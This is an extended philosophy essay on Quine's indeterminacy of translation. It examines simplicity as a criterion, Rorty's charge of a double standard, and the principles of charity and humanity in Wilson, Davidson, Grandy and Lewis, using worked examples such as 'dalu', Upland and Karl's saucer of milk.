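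Quine held that scientists choose which hypothesis to test by its simplicity and then test it by observation. But a decisive observation may come very late or never, and to that extent, he wrote, "simplicity is final arbiter". In his example, physicists could describe ordinary things with separate theories of projectiles, temperature changes, surface tension and so on. If they suppose that there are molecules, a single simpler theory has the same consequences for ordinary things. Quine thought our belief in desks and stones has the same kind of support, so he did not consider molecules a convenient fiction.

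But he doubted that there is only one simplest theory. He expected that countless theories would tie as the simplest, even if we had a record of everything that will ever stimulate anyone's senses. He therefore refused to define truth as whatever the scientific method would eventually lead us to. On his view, we judge what is true from within the theory we already hold, and we revise that theory when we find a better one.

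Martin and Smith read Quine more cautiously. They say he treated simplicity as a sign that a hypothesis has "the better chance of confirmation in future observations", not as a way to decide which of two equally well-confirmed hypotheses is true. If so, we can't use simplicity to decide which of two rival manuals is true, because both predict the same behaviour. But we can't use it to decide between two physical theories that fit all possible observations either. The remark about the final arbiter seems to give simplicity a larger role than this, and Quine never said exactly how large.

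### Short words and learnable grammars

Suppose the villagers have a short expression and a long one, and a linguist has to translate one as "rabbit" and the other as "rabbit part". The linguist would translate the short one as "rabbit", reasoning that people probably have simpler words for whole things that stand out from their surroundings. Quine did not object to this rule "unless mistaken for a substantive law of speech behavior".

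Quine still thought the length of an expression matters. He described islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and presumably no equally short sentence for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone but needs a longer one to cover both. Quine considered this a real difference between the two cultures, because one can describe it using stimulus meanings, without guessing what individual words mean.

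The expressions for rabbits and rabbit parts have the same stimulus meaning. Their lengths may show which one the villagers find handier, but not which one refers to whole rabbits. To determine that, the linguist has to assume that people everywhere reserve short words for whole things. This assumption seems hard to confirm independently, because linguists can only check it in languages that somebody has already translated, probably using the same rule.

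A manual also has to be systematic, since it must cover infinitely many sentences with a limited stock of words and rules. Once the linguist has divided the foreign sentences into words, there are fewer ways to complete the manual. The division even affects which translations people consider good, because they prefer translations whose parts match the parts of the original, and those parts depend on how the linguist divided it.

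All of this ties simplicity to the linguist's needs, but Quine gave a different reason for it in a 1987 passage that *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* reproduces. The linguist prefers translations that attribute sensible beliefs to the villagers (a form of the principle of charity), but should not make the villagers' grammar unduly complicated to get them. That would be "bad psychology", because the villagers had to learn the language, and their minds are presumably much like ours.

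Quine saw no formula for balancing odd beliefs against an odd grammar, and said that the linguist has to weigh "incommensurable values". Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, answers that Quine's own appeal to psychology supplies the missing standard. He thinks the linguist should ascribe to the villagers the beliefs and meanings that are most plausible given all the available evidence. Suppose one manual gives the villagers a tidy grammar but attributes to them the belief that stones can hear, and another gives them ordinary beliefs but a verb with thirty irregular forms. Psychologists could study how hard such a verb is for children to learn. So Bostrom is right that the choice need not be arbitrary. But judging which meaning is most plausible assumes that there is a fact about meaning, which Quine denied.

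### Three reasons to prefer the simpler manual

Quine's writings suggest three different things that simplicity could be good for:

- **Evidence about the world.** The passages on molecules support this for physics. Quine never said it about translation manuals.
- **Evidence about speakers.** The 1987 passage supports this. If a manual implies that the villagers mastered a hopelessly complicated grammar, it is probably wrong about how they learn and use their language.
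- **Convenience for the translator.** *Word and Object* supports this with its remarks about short words and finite manuals. So does Quine's late statement that manuals are better or worse "rather than flatly right and wrong".

A translation manual can be convenient without being correct. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German into perfect English but puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful, since a secretary could delete the extra words, but its translations would all be wrong. As Bostrom recognises, one might reply that people who delete the words are really using the standard manual.

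The 1987 passage weakens the view that simplicity is only a convenience. There are facts about how villagers learn their language, and a linguist can be wrong about them. Suppose the linguist thinks the villagers make plurals by adding "-ti" to a noun, while a colleague thinks they memorise every plural separately. The two could teach the villagers a new noun and see whether they add "-ti" without being told. If they do, the simpler account is better because it describes the speakers more accurately, even if the linguist finds it less convenient.

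But a test like this doesn't help with "dalu". The foreign physicist learned one short word by laying rods end to end, whether we translate it as "length" or as "length divided by 2^*h*". The division is part of the English phrase, and the physicist did not have to learn it. So when two manuals ascribe the same grammar and the same learning to the speakers, the 1987 passage gives no reason to think the simpler one is more accurate. Its simplicity could still be merely a convenience.

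### Changing the home language

We can make this more precise by counting rules. Suppose the physicist's language has three words for size: "dalu", "ven" and "orm". Manual A translates them into English as "length", "width" and "thickness", with three rules. Manual B uses the same three English words but adds the rule "Divide every size by 2^*h*", so it has four.

Now suppose the translator speaks an invented language, Upland, instead of English. Upland has no words for length, width and thickness, but it has "reach", which we would explain as length divided by 2^*h*, and similar words for the other two. Manual B can now pair the physicist's three words directly with three Upland words, while Manual A needs the extra rule "Multiply every size by 2^*h*".

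| Home language | Rules in manual A | Rules in manual B | Simpler manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 4 | A |
| Upland | 4 | 3 | B |

The ranking has reversed, although the physicist says and does exactly the same things as before.

Defining "reach" requires mentioning height, but that doesn't make the word artificial, because Upland speakers would also have to mention height to explain "length" as reach multiplied by 2^*h*. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented colour word "grue", which applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" would need to mention the date to explain "green".

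If simplicity is only a convenience, the reversal doesn't matter. English speakers should use manual A and Upland speakers manual B, because each group wants a manual it can use easily. But if we treat the number of rules as evidence of what "dalu" means, the reversal does matter, because the physicist's meaning presumably doesn't depend on whether the visitor who writes the manual speaks English or Upland.

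Not every ranking will reverse, however. Suppose the physicist's language also has the plural ending "-ti", and manual D agrees with manual A except on twenty nouns for invisible spirits. After each of these nouns, D gives "-ti" a different meaning, such as "sleeping" or "northern". Nobody can check these translations by observation. D needs twenty more rules than A, and it still needs twenty more if we translate into Upland, because switching to Upland adds one rule to each manual.

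In general, let *S*_E(*M*) be the smallest number of rules that manual *M* needs for translation into English, and *S*_U(*M*) the smallest number for translation into Upland. Let *c* be the number of rules it takes to convert English into Upland or Upland into English. Anyone who has the English version of a manual can make an Upland version by adding the *c* conversion rules, and the same works in the other direction. So the two scores can differ by at most *c*:

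|*S*_E(*M*) − *S*_U(*M*)| ≤ *c*

Changing the home language might raise one manual's score by up to *c* and lower its rival's by up to *c*, so a lead of more than 2*c* cannot reverse. In this example *c* is 1, so Manual A's lead of one rule over B could reverse, but its lead of twenty over D could not. D would look simpler than A only in a home language that differs from English in many more ways, perhaps one with a special word for each of the twenty odd plurals.

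Simplicity is therefore a fairly good reason to reject manuals that are full of unconnected exceptions. Children would also find it hard to learn twenty exceptions that nobody's behaviour reveals, so considerations of learning point the same way. But the rivals that concerned Quine are as systematic as the manuals we prefer. If a short conversion rule turns one into the other, a count of rules mostly tells us about the language we happen to speak. (A theorem about inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour raises a related problem for simplicity.)

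One could argue that English is a better language for this purpose than Upland by appealing to Lewis's view that some properties are more eligible for reference than others, which might favour "length" over "reach". The simpler manual would then have a claim to be correct, but that claim would depend on Lewis's view of reference, which counting the manuals' rules would not establish.

The same reversal happens in physics. Theory *A*, according to which things keep their length as you carry them uphill, becomes in Upland the theory that everything loses half its reach with each kilometre. Theory *B*, according to which everything doubles in length with each kilometre, becomes the theory that things keep their reach. If simplicity is a poor guide to meaning because it depends on the home language, it seems to be an equally poor guide to whether beams grow. Quine therefore needs some other reason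 to treat translation differently from physics.

### The charge of a double standard

Chomsky had already complained that Quine held linguists to a stricter standard than physicists. The philosopher Richard Rorty developed the complaint in *Indeterminacy of translation and of truth* (2014), a paper that he first published in 1972. (*Word and Object* has a section called "The double standard", but Quine used the phrase for his own practice of allowing talk of beliefs in daily life and excluding it from fundamental science.)

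The charge is hard to answer when put in terms of simplicity, which physicists and linguists both use to choose among theories. Quine accepted that electrons exist even though rival physical theories might tie, because he judged truth from within the theory he held. A linguist who has adopted manual A could likewise say, from within that manual, that "dalu" means length. So a possible tie between manuals should not count against meanings any more than a possible tie between physical theories counts against electrons.

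Leach and Tartaglia, in *Mind, Language, and Metaphilosophy*, summarize Rorty as concluding that Quine must either give up objective facts everywhere, including in physics, or accept them in linguistics too. Rorty preferred to give them up. He thought the indeterminacy of translation differs from the openness of other theories only because it surprises us, since we don't feel we are applying a theory when we understand what somebody says.

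Rorty (1997), in *Davidson between Wittgenstein and Tarski*, restated the objection. He argued that Quine had never given "fact of the matter" a satisfactory sense, and that Quine's own earlier work had blurred the distinction the phrase was supposed to mark. For Rorty, the language of physics and the language of belief are both tools for coping with the world, as different as a screwdriver and a wrench, and neither is closer to reality. He granted that we have to take far more into account to say what someone believes than to describe most other things, but he did not see why this complexity should mean that there is no fact about what the person believes.

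Rorty had been puzzled that Davidson, whom he admired, agreed with Quine about this. A paper by Bjørn Ramberg made him more sympathetic. Ramberg suggested that talk about persons is special because people can describe things only if they belong to a community whose members hold one another to standards. We can do without many vocabularies, but not the one we use to criticise each other's descriptions. Rorty accepted this as a better account of what Davidson was trying to say. His change of mind doesn't help Quine much, since he still thought the phrase "fact of the matter" was a distraction.

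Quine's best answer is probably the one Bilgrami (1998) gives in *Comment on Rorty*, which appeals to Quine's physicalism. Unlike theories *A* and *B*, which differ about the physical state of a beam, the two manuals do not differ about any physical state. Bilgrami points out that this answer does not require the prejudice against talk of beliefs that Rorty had suspected.

Bilgrami adds Davidson's point that when we say what people believe, we don't attribute some further object to them, as we do when we say that they carry a certain gene. Two manuals can therefore describe the same beliefs differently without disagreeing about what exists, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On this view, statements about beliefs can still be true or false. That makes Quine less hostile to beliefs than Rorty supposed, but it also makes it harder to say that the manuals really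 contradict each other.

Quine can use Bilgrami's answer to explain why simplicity supports electrons and not meanings. Molecules made physics simpler by replacing several separate theories with one, and meanings would have to simplify our theory in the same way. If we already have the simplest theory of everything else, and adding "'Dalu' means length" doesn't improve any prediction or explanation, the addition only makes the theory longer. Meanings would then fail a standard that applies equally to physics and linguistics. Quine comes close to this argument in *Word and Object* when he says that assuming objectively correct translations promises "little gain in scientific insight".

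This is a good reply to the charge of unfairness, but the appeal to physical states is not its main support. Martin and Smith point out that chemistry, geology and economics also go beyond the facts at lower levels, and that each adds some openness of its own. This does not exclude them from our theory of nature, so Quine needs a separate reason to exclude meanings, which has to be that meanings explain nothing.

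### Do meanings explain anything?

Martin and Smith think this was Quine's real complaint, and they call indeterminacy "something of a red herring". Quine had compared explanations that appeal to ideas in the mind to Molière's joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also thought that a cat's bodily states when it wants to get onto a certain roof might vary too much for any manageable anatomical description to cover them all.

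In *Indeterminacy of translation and of truth* (1972), Rorty similarly separates the claim that meanings explain little from the claim that translation is open in a way that physics is not. He considers the first claim much more important than the fact that several manuals fit a speaker's dispositions. To support the first claim, one has to examine the explanations that people actually give and show that they are poor.

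Many of those explanations do not look poor. If a driver hears that a bridge is closed, turns round, phones home and arrives late, we can explain this behaviour by saying that the driver understood and believed the warning. An account that mentioned only nerve cells would be far longer. The shorter explanation seems to offer the kind of simplification that persuaded Quine to accept molecules. He could say that such explanations are indispensable in practice but are not fundamental science, but he would then need a reason to discount the simplification they provide.

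Even so, the success of such explanations would not show that manual A is right and manual B is wrong. Both manuals ascribe beliefs that explain why the physicist measures a beam and is pleased with the result. To choose between them, we would need something that one explains better than the other.

As an example of useful behavioural evidence, Martin and Smith cite work by Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever, who played a click while people listened to a sentence. Listeners tended to report the click as nearer to a boundary between phrases than it was, which suggests that they divide sentences into phrases as they listen. A result like this could count against a manual that divides sentences in the wrong places, but it can't help us choose between manuals A and B, which divide them in the same places.

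A more promising experiment might test whether the physicist needs to know the height of a place to judge an object's dalu. If the physicist can judge it just as quickly without knowing the height, an English-speaking psychologist might conclude that "dalu" can't mean "length divided by 2^*h*". But an Upland-speaking psychologist could conclude from the same result that "dalu" can't mean "reach multiplied by 2^*h*", which is how manual A translates it into Upland.

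## Charity: choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker mostly right

Translators who cannot choose between two manuals by simplicity could ask which one makes the speakers right more often. If one manual has the villagers saying that rabbits are furry and the other that rabbits are made of glass, nearly everyone will trust the first. The principle of charity makes this habit a rule: translators should choose the interpretation that makes the speaker mostly right and consistent.

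### Who is Caesar?

The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in a paper about how words get connected to things. Siantonas (2023) starts a history of the principle with Wilson's example. A man called Charles has used the name "Caesar" in five sentences, and we want to know whom he is referring to. We understand the rest of his vocabulary but know no Roman history. When Wilson imagines checking every individual in the universe against these sentences, two men stand out.

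| Charles's sentence | Julius Caesar | Boudica's husband |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul. | true | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon. | true | false |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March. | true | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction). | true | false |
| Caesar was married to Boudica. | false | true |
| Number true | 4 | 1 |

Wilson's rule, which Jackman also quotes, is to take the name as referring to whoever makes "the largest possible number" of Charles's statements true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

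Wilson hardly defended the rule, but Siantonas suggests a defence. When Charles says "Caesar conquered Gaul", we can treat him as if he had also said, "Let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul." Charles's five statements then set five conditions. Nobody meets all of them, so we pick the person who meets the most.

However, the count of true sentences can depend on accidents. Siantonas imagines that Charles once memorised eight sentences about Caesar, four true and four false, and has since forgotten three of the false ones. Suppose all four false sentences were true of Boudica's husband. The two men would then have tied at four true sentences each until Charles forgot those three, and it is odd to think that forgetting them settled whom he was talking about.

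Wilson's count also works only because we already understand "conquered Gaul" and the other predicates. If we could reinterpret those too, a proxy function would let any candidate make as many of the statements true as Julius Caesar does.

### Silliness and bad translation

Quine cited Wilson in a footnote to *Word and Object* but used the idea more cautiously. His maxim was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than a miracle. If a translation implies that a whole village is making an elementary mistake in logic, the translator is more likely to be wrong than the villagers, because translators often make mistakes.

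Quine used the maxim of charity against reports of "prelogical" peoples who accept plain contradictions. His tests for translating "and" and "not" already rule out such reports. We reason the same way about speakers of our own language. If you ask a friend whether she is happy and she answers "Yes and no", you assume that she is happy about some things and unhappy about others.

This seems to conflict with Quine's view that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation is true. If physicists could give up a law of logic, presumably villagers could too. The two views are compatible if Quine meant only that we would need extraordinary evidence to be convinced that a people had given one up.

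*Rationality and Charity* (1983) argues, partly on anthropological grounds, that translators can be justified in interpreting people as contradicting themselves or believing absurd things. It adds that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret behaviour as irrational. For example, a gambler may agree that coins have no memory and still insist that tails is due after five heads. We don't conclude that we have misunderstood the word "due". Quine could accept this example, because his maxim applies only "beyond a certain point", which he never specified.

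Quine also wanted translators to avoid attributing extreme errors to speakers, which is a weaker demand than making as many of their sentences true as possible. Siantonas describes Quine's use of charity as a check on translations that the linguist has reached by other means. But charity can only be a check where a translation can be wrong. If two manuals both fit everything the speakers would say and do, Quine cannot hold that the one attributing sillier beliefs to them is probably mistaken, only that we would rather not use it.

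### Davidson's method

Davidson gave charity a much larger role than Quine did. Quine's linguist matches foreign sentences with sentences in the linguist's own language, whereas Davidson's interpreter works out the conditions under which each foreign sentence is true. The difference matters because someone who knew neither Hungarian nor Frisian would learn nothing about the world from a perfect manual for translating Hungarian into Frisian.

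Whether people accept a sentence depends both on what it means and on what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson called holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces". In his example, a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in front of the rudder on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. Davidson thought the second explanation more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view.

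The interpreter starts by recording which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. One can often tell that people hold a sentence true without knowing what it means, although laughter might suggest that they are joking. Siantonas describes a German speaker, Kurt, who says "Es regnet" only when it is raining. On a cloudy day, someone on the far side of the room says it because condensation is running down the window. Kurt, who is standing next to the glass, seems to disagree.

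The interpreter then assumes that Kurt reasons consistently and is mostly right about his surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two assumptions coherence and correspondence. Coherence helps the interpreter to find the words for "and" and "not". Correspondence allows the step from the first of these statements to the second:

1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true if and only if it is raining near him.
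2. "Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it if and only if it is raining near him.

Without charity, the first statement would not support the second. For all the interpreter knew, "Es regnet" could mean that the sun is shining, and Kurt could be wrong about the weather every time he says it.

Finally, the interpreter builds a theory with a finite number of rules that yields a statement like the second one for every sentence of the language. Davidson adapted this kind of theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Here is a small one for a fragment of German:

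- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "Das" refers to whatever the speaker is pointing at.
- "Ist weiss" is true of all and only white things, and "ist kalt" of all and only cold things.
- A sentence that joins one of the first two words to one of these predicates is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the word refers to.
- Two sentences joined by "und" are true together if and only if each is true.

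| German sentence | True if and only if |
|---|---|
| Schnee ist weiss. | Snow is white. |
| Das ist kalt. | The thing the speaker is pointing at is cold at that moment. |
| Schnee ist weiss und das ist kalt. | Snow is white, and the thing the speaker is pointing at is cold at that moment. |

These few rules already cover infinitely many sentences, because "und" can join sentences that themselves contain "und".

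An interpreter's theory must produce true results, but that alone seems too weak a test. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true too, since snow is white and grass is green. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson replied that we must look at the rules that produce the result. A theory might produce this one by letting "Schnee" refer to grass and making "ist weiss" true of green things. But then Kurt would be wrong whenever he pointed at snow and said "Das ist weiss", which gives the interpreter a reason to reject the theory. Davidson also required that the results hold as laws and not by coincidence. This result fails that test, because if snow were blue, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

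Davidson wanted interpreters to make speakers right as far as possible, but "subject to considerations of simplicity". He also wanted them to take into account what they know about people's upbringing and about which mistakes are easy to explain.

### Could someone be wrong about almost everything?

Davidson wrote that "charity is forced on us" because until we have matched most of a speaker's sentences with truths, "there are no mistakes to make." He later told the philosopher Ernie Lepore that "charity" was a misnomer, since the principle is a condition for understanding people at all and has nothing to do with being kind to them.

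He also thought that having beliefs requires being right about many things. Siantonas gives the example of someone who says, "There is milk in the fridge." We normally assume that this person also believes there is a fridge in the house and that fridges are cold. If the person thought that fridges were warm, had feathers and laid eggs, we would doubt that the remark was about a fridge. A false belief therefore seems to be about something in particular only if the person also holds related true beliefs. On this view, a creature that appears to be wrong about nearly everything either has no beliefs or has beliefs we have misinterpreted.

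Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds a gap in the argument from interpretation. Even if nobody could discover a speaker's beliefs without assuming that most of them are true, it doesn't follow that nobody could have mostly false beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs are private objects in the mind could accept everything Davidson says about the interpreter's method, because an interpreter can't observe such objects.

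According to Ellis, Davidson needs a further premise, that for every being with thoughts, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs from everything it does or would do. Davidson accepted this, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought." But the fact that we understand one another shows only that some thinkers are interpretable, not that all are. McGinn and the philosopher John Searle both reject the premise. McGinn thinks that a person who systematically refused to believe what he perceived could exist but would be impossible to interpret.

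Beliefs explain behaviour. You take an umbrella because you believe it might rain, and perhaps every belief would affect what you did in some situation. This isn't enough to defend the premise, because behaviour can depend on a belief without revealing it. The machine in Lewis's example acts the same way whether it wants diamonds and expects diamonds, or wants fakes and expects fakes.

Even if the premise is true, it implies only that some possible interpreter would agree with the thinker about most things, and that interpreter might share the thinker's mistakes. To get from agreement to truth, Davidson argued that our most basic beliefs are generally about the things that cause them.

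The example of the fridge doesn't depend on interpreters, so it avoids Ellis's objection. It suggests that nobody can have a belief about fridges and no other beliefs. It is less clear whether the other beliefs must be mostly true. People who thought the stars were small lamps fixed to a dome were wrong about the stars' size, distance and composition, but they were surely thinking about the stars, because they could see them. Whether someone's beliefs are about a thing may therefore depend more on contact with it than on how many of those beliefs are true.

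A harder case for Davidson is a brain in a vat, stimulated to have the experiences of an ordinary human life. Siantonas thinks it is natural to describe the brain as having many beliefs about an outside world, many of them false. To interpret the brain as mostly right, we must take its apparent beliefs about trees to be about whatever in the apparatus causes them. A defender of Davidson can accept this result, but others need not, because it is not an obvious truth about belief.

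### What charity leaves open

Charity rules out theories that make speakers wrong for no reason, such as the one on which "Schnee" refers to grass. It cannot rule out a proxy function, which leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged. It also cannot settle whether the villagers' word "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit stages, since their answers about gavagais are correct on both manuals.

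The meaning a translator gives the foreign physicist's word "dalu" under the principle of charity depends on the translator's own physics, much as simplicity depends on the translator's language. A translator who believes theory *A*, on which beams keep their length uphill, will choose manual A, because that makes the physicist right. A translator who believes theory *B*, on which beams grow uphill, will choose manual B for the same reason. Both have followed the principle correctly, because an interpreter can judge who is right only by the interpreter's own opinions.

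Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, because several theories could make equally good sense of everything a speaker says. But he did not share Quine's conclusion that there is no fact about what the speaker means. He compared the rival theories to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different numbers. Similarly, he held that meaning is the structure all the acceptable theories share.

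The comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit suits proxy functions well, because they too convert one description into another by a rule. It also suits the two translators if we treat each one's physics and manual as a package, since theory *A* with manual A makes the physicist right, and so does theory *B* with manual B. The comparison fails if we keep one translator's physics and change only the manual, because the physicist then goes from being right to being wrong, whereas converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate reading inaccurate.

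Charity leads an interpreter to reject whichever manual makes the speaker wrong. It removes fewer conflicts of this kind than a follower of Davidson might hope, because two interpretations sometimes make the speaker wrong equally often. Suppose your friend at the harbour makes two remarks.

| Your friend's remark | "Yawl" means yawl | "Yawl" means ketch |
|---|---|---|
| "That boat is a yawl" (said of a ketch) | false | true |
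| "A yawl has its smaller mast behind the rudder" | true | false |

On the first interpretation, your friend has misidentified the boat. On the second, your friend has identified it correctly but is wrong about where such boats have their masts. Further conversation would usually favor one interpretation, but Quine's thesis implies that in some cases no amount of conversation would. Davidson did not deny this. When other people think differently from us, he wrote, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence" can force us to decide that they differ from us in their beliefs rather than in their concepts.

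A tie like this resembles the choice of a temperature scale only if both interpretations record the same facts. On both, your friend accepts the two sentences in the same situations. But your friend was right about the boat on one interpretation and wrong on the other, so on Davidson's view, whether your friend was right cannot be a definite fact about your friend's words and beliefs. This is much harder to accept than the idea that neither temperature scale is the real one, because most people think that someone who calls a ketch a yawl either has or has not made a mistake about the boat. The comparison therefore makes indeterminacy look harmless when both interpretations assign the same truth values, but is less reassuring when they assign different ones.

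### Truths that nobody could have known

Another objection is that charity can make speakers seem too well informed. Suppose the villagers say that tavi gathers in clouds, causes lightning and can kill. All three claims are true if we translate "tavi" as "electric charge" and false if we translate it as "an angry spirit", so charity favors the first translation. But if the villagers have never studied electricity and leave out food to calm the tavi, that translation credits them with knowledge they had no way of getting.

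Suppose that theory *B* is true, so that beams grow as people carry them uphill, although no measurement could reveal it. If the correct interpretation is the one that makes the physicist's beliefs true, regardless of what interpreters think is true, then manual B is correct, and the physicist has believed all along that beams double in length, without any evidence that they do.

Davidson's reliance on truth also led him to suggest that nobody has ever believed that the earth is flat, because someone so wrong about the earth might not be thinking of the earth at all. Siantonas objects that the belief was reasonable until people had good evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see from distant places. Aristotle argued against the belief and named philosophers who held it, including Anaximenes and Democritus. If Davidson's suggestion is right, those philosophers did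 not make that mistake, but Aristotle was wrong about what they thought.

Davidson had partly anticipated the objection. Jackman thinks that most of the usual objections misrepresent what the principle requires. As early as 1973, Davidson allowed for errors that make sense in the circumstances, and moved from speaking of "maximising" agreement to "optimising" it. With this allowance, an interpreter can translate "tavi" as a spirit, because it is easy to see how people without modern physics might come to believe in one. But the interpreter must then judge which beliefs would be reasonable for the villagers, not just count truths. The principle of humanity makes such judgements central.

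The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject knows the most, rather than the one on which the subject has the most true beliefs. Knowledge requires truth, but he holds that it also requires that you could not easily have been wrong. Siantonas gives the example of someone who mistakes a screen for a window. The screen shows random weather, and it happens to show rain while rain is falling outside. The person's belief that it is raining is true but is not knowledge, so ascribing it does not count in an interpretation's favor. Neither does ascribing true beliefs about electric charge to villagers who have no evidence about charge.

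Siantonas thinks this proposal is still too simple and prefers the interpretation on which the subject is best disposed to gain knowledge. The brain in the vat forms its beliefs in ways that would give it knowledge in ordinary surroundings, so we can interpret it as having ordinary beliefs even though it knows very little about the world outside the vat.

Replacing truth with knowledge also changes the case of the physicist. If theory *B* is true, the physicist's belief about beams is true under manual B, but no observation favours it over its rival. If knowledge requires such evidence, the physicist does not know that beams grow, and charity gives no reason to prefer manual B. The same holds for manual A if theory *A* is true. Charity based on knowledge therefore gives a manual no credit for attributing an undetectable truth to the physicist, but it no longer helps a translator decide what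 "dalu" means.

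## Humanity and rationality: choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker intelligible

Paul has just arrived at a party. He looks at a guest who seems to be holding a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The guest is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

Grandy (1973), in *Reference, meaning, and belief*, argued against the rule of making speakers right as often as possible with the example of Paul, who mistakes the man in front of him for a philosopher. The rule implies that Paul is talking about a man in the garden, because that would make his remark true. But Paul doesn't know anyone is in the garden, so he is surely talking about the man in front of him.

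Grandy proposed the principle of humanity instead. It favours the interpretation on which a person's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world as ours are. Daniel Dennett, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, described it as ascribing the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". While charity in its simplest form maximises the number of truths a person believes, humanity maximises the person's likeness to us, even when this means ascribing a mistake that we would have made too. It therefore allows the villagers' "tavi" to mean an angry spirit.

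The party is a weaker objection to Davidson, who came to allow for errors that are easy to explain, as Paul's is.

According to Siantonas, Grandy also thought that we wouldn't ascribe to Paul any belief about the man in the garden because a belief about something requires a causal connection to it, and Paul has none to that man. Grandy drew the same conclusion about what Paul's words refer to.

Grandy holds that the purpose of translation is to predict what people will do. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance, because in his place we would care more about the wedding than about looking clumsy. If we instead translated him as wanting to dance with an abacus, in the belief that this would halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we would have no idea what he would do next. Such a translation is useless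 for prediction, which is why Grandy called humanity a "pragmatic constraint". Quine could agree with all of this, since a manual can be useless without being false.

### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) went beyond seeking a practical rule and asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that the paper began as a response to Davidson.

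Davidson's interpreter starts with a speaker's observable behaviour, mainly which sentences the speaker holds true and when. Lewis started with every physical fact about his speaker, Karl, including the state of each particle in his body, his whole history and what he would have done in other circumstances. No real interpreter could collect all this, but Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine *these* facts?", not how anyone could find out about Karl. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. Quine would have agreed, so he and Lewis did not disagree about physicalism.

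Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place. |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truly and expects others to. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it when there is no lion, and believes there is a lion when he hears it. |
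| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences. |
| Manifestation | What Karl would say normally shows what he believes. |
| Triangle | Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis kept the name "charity", but his version is closer to humanity. It requires a method *m* of forming beliefs from evidence, and a set *v* of basic values, that Karl shares with us:

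- *m*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and *m*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs
- *v*(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and *v*(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

The matches are only approximate because upbringing also affects how people reason and what they like. Karl may have learned to enjoy raw eel.

Lewis preferred to apply the constraints in a particular order. We first use Charity and Rationalization to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour. From those beliefs and desires, we work out what his sentences mean, using Truthfulness and Generativity. We then use the Triangle Principle to identify which sentences of his own language express his beliefs, and Manifestation should hold automatically. Davidson instead began with the sentences that Karl accepts and solved for beliefs and meanings together. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem might have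 many solutions while the full problem had only one, because Davidson made too little use of what people do when they are not talking.

### Why did Karl put out the milk?

Suppose Karl puts a saucer of milk outside his back door while his neighbour watches from a window. Karl has often seen the neighbour's cat drink milk there. As he puts the saucer down he says "Ilkmay", which everyone in his community says when there is milk around. Many pairs of beliefs and desires might explain what he does and says.

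| Karl wants | Karl believes | Removed by |
|---|---|---|
| to feed the cat | the cat will drink the milk | nothing so far |
| to please the neighbour | the neighbour likes people who feed the cat | nothing so far |
| to feed the cat | the cat never touches milk but would eat the fish in his fridge | Rationalization, since he had better reason to put out the fish |
| to keep the cat away | milk repels cats | Charity, since he has seen the cat drink it |
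| milk on his doorstep, for its own sake | there is milk in the saucer | Charity, since we can't make sense of such a basic desire |
| to feed the cat | the cat will drink the milk, and the neighbour is a foreigner | Manifestation, if he would say that the neighbour is a local and has no reason to lie |

The other constraints limit what his words can mean. Truthfulness rules out reading "Ilkmay" as meaning that there is water about, because Karl would then be saying something he believed to be false, with no reason to deceive anyone. Generativity counts against letting the word mean milk on weekdays and water on Sundays. Once we settle that "Ilkmay" means there is milk about, the Triangle Principle rules out saying that Karl accepts the sentence but doesn't believe there is milk.

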